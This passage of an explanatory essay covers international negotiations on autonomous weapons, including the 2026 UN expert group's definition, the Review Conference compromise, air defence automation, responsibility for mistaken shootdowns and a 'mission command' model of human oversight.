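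A weapon falls outside the definition when the people planning or carrying out the attack choose a specific target or specific group of targets. In den Bosch distinguished between a general class of targets and a particular formation that those people have identified. "Any missile approaching this ship" is a class, so a Phalanx in automatic mode counts as autonomous. Ten drones that an operator has marked on a screen are probably a specific group. Norway understood the wording to require a group that is together in space and time, such as one convoy on one road. Ten drones approaching from different directions might not qualify as a specific group on that reading.

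In den Bosch did not name the states that wanted a definition based on purpose, but several governments have taken positions that would leave air defences more freedom. Türkiye stated its understanding that the text permits autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a human has authorised, and does not require constant direct control. Israel opposed an extra condition that people must also have determined the moment of engagement, arguing that they have already made the critical judgement once they have chosen the target. China warned that the same condition would bring in many non-autonomous weapons, such as the passively triggered ones armies have used since the First World War. In 2018 China had favoured a ban only on weapons that, among other features, nobody could stop once started, which would exclude any air defence that a person could shut down.

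Earlier drafts restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The July 2026 version dropped this limit, and the ICRC wants it restored. Dropping it makes little difference to missile defence, because missiles are military by nature, but it makes the text more permissive toward autonomous attacks on trucks and buildings. Governments that want to protect only their air defences could accept the limit with little effect on those defences.

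The same draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and called for predictability and explainability. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, in den Bosch presented a later revision that no longer required states to ensure understanding, only to ensure that it is possible. He presented the adopted report the following week and described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). A well-tested neural network could meet a requirement about effects even if nobody can interpret its inner layers.

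### What the Review Conference decided

By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations on a binding agreement before the convention's Review Conference in November. Khaama Press reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons have advantages under humanitarian law, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

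The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates settled on the word "develop" after some objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

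This decision does not require any change to air defences. The expert group's definition includes defensive systems but is not binding, and Türkiye has stressed that the definition does not predetermine future understandings, so governments can reopen the question. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997, but it would bind the United States, Russia or Israel only if they joined.

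### Has air defence already lowered the standard?

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many governments and campaigners adopted it without agreeing on a definition. Bode and Watts argue that the use of air defence systems had already been defining it in practice for decades. In their view, control has become meaningless, partly because the machine is too fast and its task too complex for operators to deliberate. The human role has also shrunk a little with each function handed to the machine, until a supervisor who can do almost nothing seems normal. They call this an unspoken norm that undercuts the standard diplomats are trying to write. They note that at least 89 armed forces use air defence systems.

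Their evidence is the catalogue of 28 systems and four studies of failures, including the Patriot shootdowns and the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. A catalogue of automatic features does not establish how often crews use them, and not all of the failures are evidence of too much automation. Patriot's history supports the argument better, because the Army first told crews not to use automatic mode, then made it the default. However, the Air Force's later control over firing shows that the trend can reverse.

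The use of Phalanx as a precedent for automatic fire against drones also fits their argument.

The opposing view is that a treaty should exempt proven defences such as Phalanx, because governments that rely on them would refuse to sign a rule requiring real scrutiny of each shot. The ICRC wants a treaty but partly agrees about the record of these defences, and it cites supervised close-in weapons as evidence that armed forces can work within limits.

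A treaty that exempted "defensive systems" would exempt even a Patriot battery operating among many friendly aircraft or a new turret with untested software. It would be better to cover all defensive systems and, when a crew would have only seconds to respond, require the scrutiny before they switch on automatic fire. Bode and Watts would probably object, since they regard control at the point of use as decisive and warn that even strict training is not a complete solution.

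### Who is responsible for a wrong shot

If an opaque system shoots down an airliner, the operator may have seen only a hostile symbol, the commander may have followed approved rules, and the engineers may not have anticipated the conditions that day. Criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, and perhaps nobody had either. Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap. The ICRC replies that people remain accountable for every attack they plan, decide on or carry out, and cannot transfer that duty to a machine. A commander who activates a weapon without understanding what it might hit is at fault for activating it.

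This reply may not cover every case. Suppose that, in snow, a turret's recognition model mistakes a medical helicopter for a drone. If the commander knew that nobody had tested the model in snow, the fault is largely the commander's. If the supplier hid a failed test, or an official approved the turret without asking for a test, the fault is theirs instead. But if the tests were thorough and this was one of the rare errors expected from the results, perhaps no individual did anything wrong.

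The state can still be responsible, because it answers for its armed forces' actions even if no one meant harm. States often resist admitting responsibility. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air 655 but accepted no legal liability. Compensation also doesn't show what went wrong inside a computer. To find out, investigators would need the model, its training data and a log of the engagement, but Türkiye insisted in a September statement that the expert group's report does not require states to share source code or training data. The chair also pared down a paragraph on accountability to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

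In practice, blame can fall on whoever was nearest to the decision, such as the captain of the USS Gettysburg or the tactical director in the Patriot shootdown of Lieutenant White. An opaque model would make this worse, because investigators can reconstruct what a person did more easily than why a network produced its output. Responsibility would be easier to trace if named officials signed for the training data, the tests and the decision to switch the weapon on.

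### From control to command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the search for meaningful control starts from the wrong idea, because "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a human who manages its every action. The paper notes that the UN expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It proposes modelling the relationship between human and machine on mission command, a practice that began in the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve that result.

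Air defence already works partly this way, since a captain who loads firing rules and switches on automatic mode directs future shots without choosing each one. Responsibility is also clear under the proposal, because the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues draw on assigns responsibility, authority and accountability to the commander.

But the ICRC's limits on area, time and targets are forms of control, and none of them requires a person to approve each shot. Mission command also depends on trust and shared understanding, and in their own comparison Hepworth and colleagues rate machines "yes and no" on several of its principles. A lieutenant ordered to protect a carrier knows without being told not to shoot down the carrier's own jets, and can be questioned afterwards if it happens. A recognition model has only the examples and limits that people gave it. If a commander cannot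 tell when the model will fail, calling the relationship command makes that officer answerable for errors he or she could not foresee.
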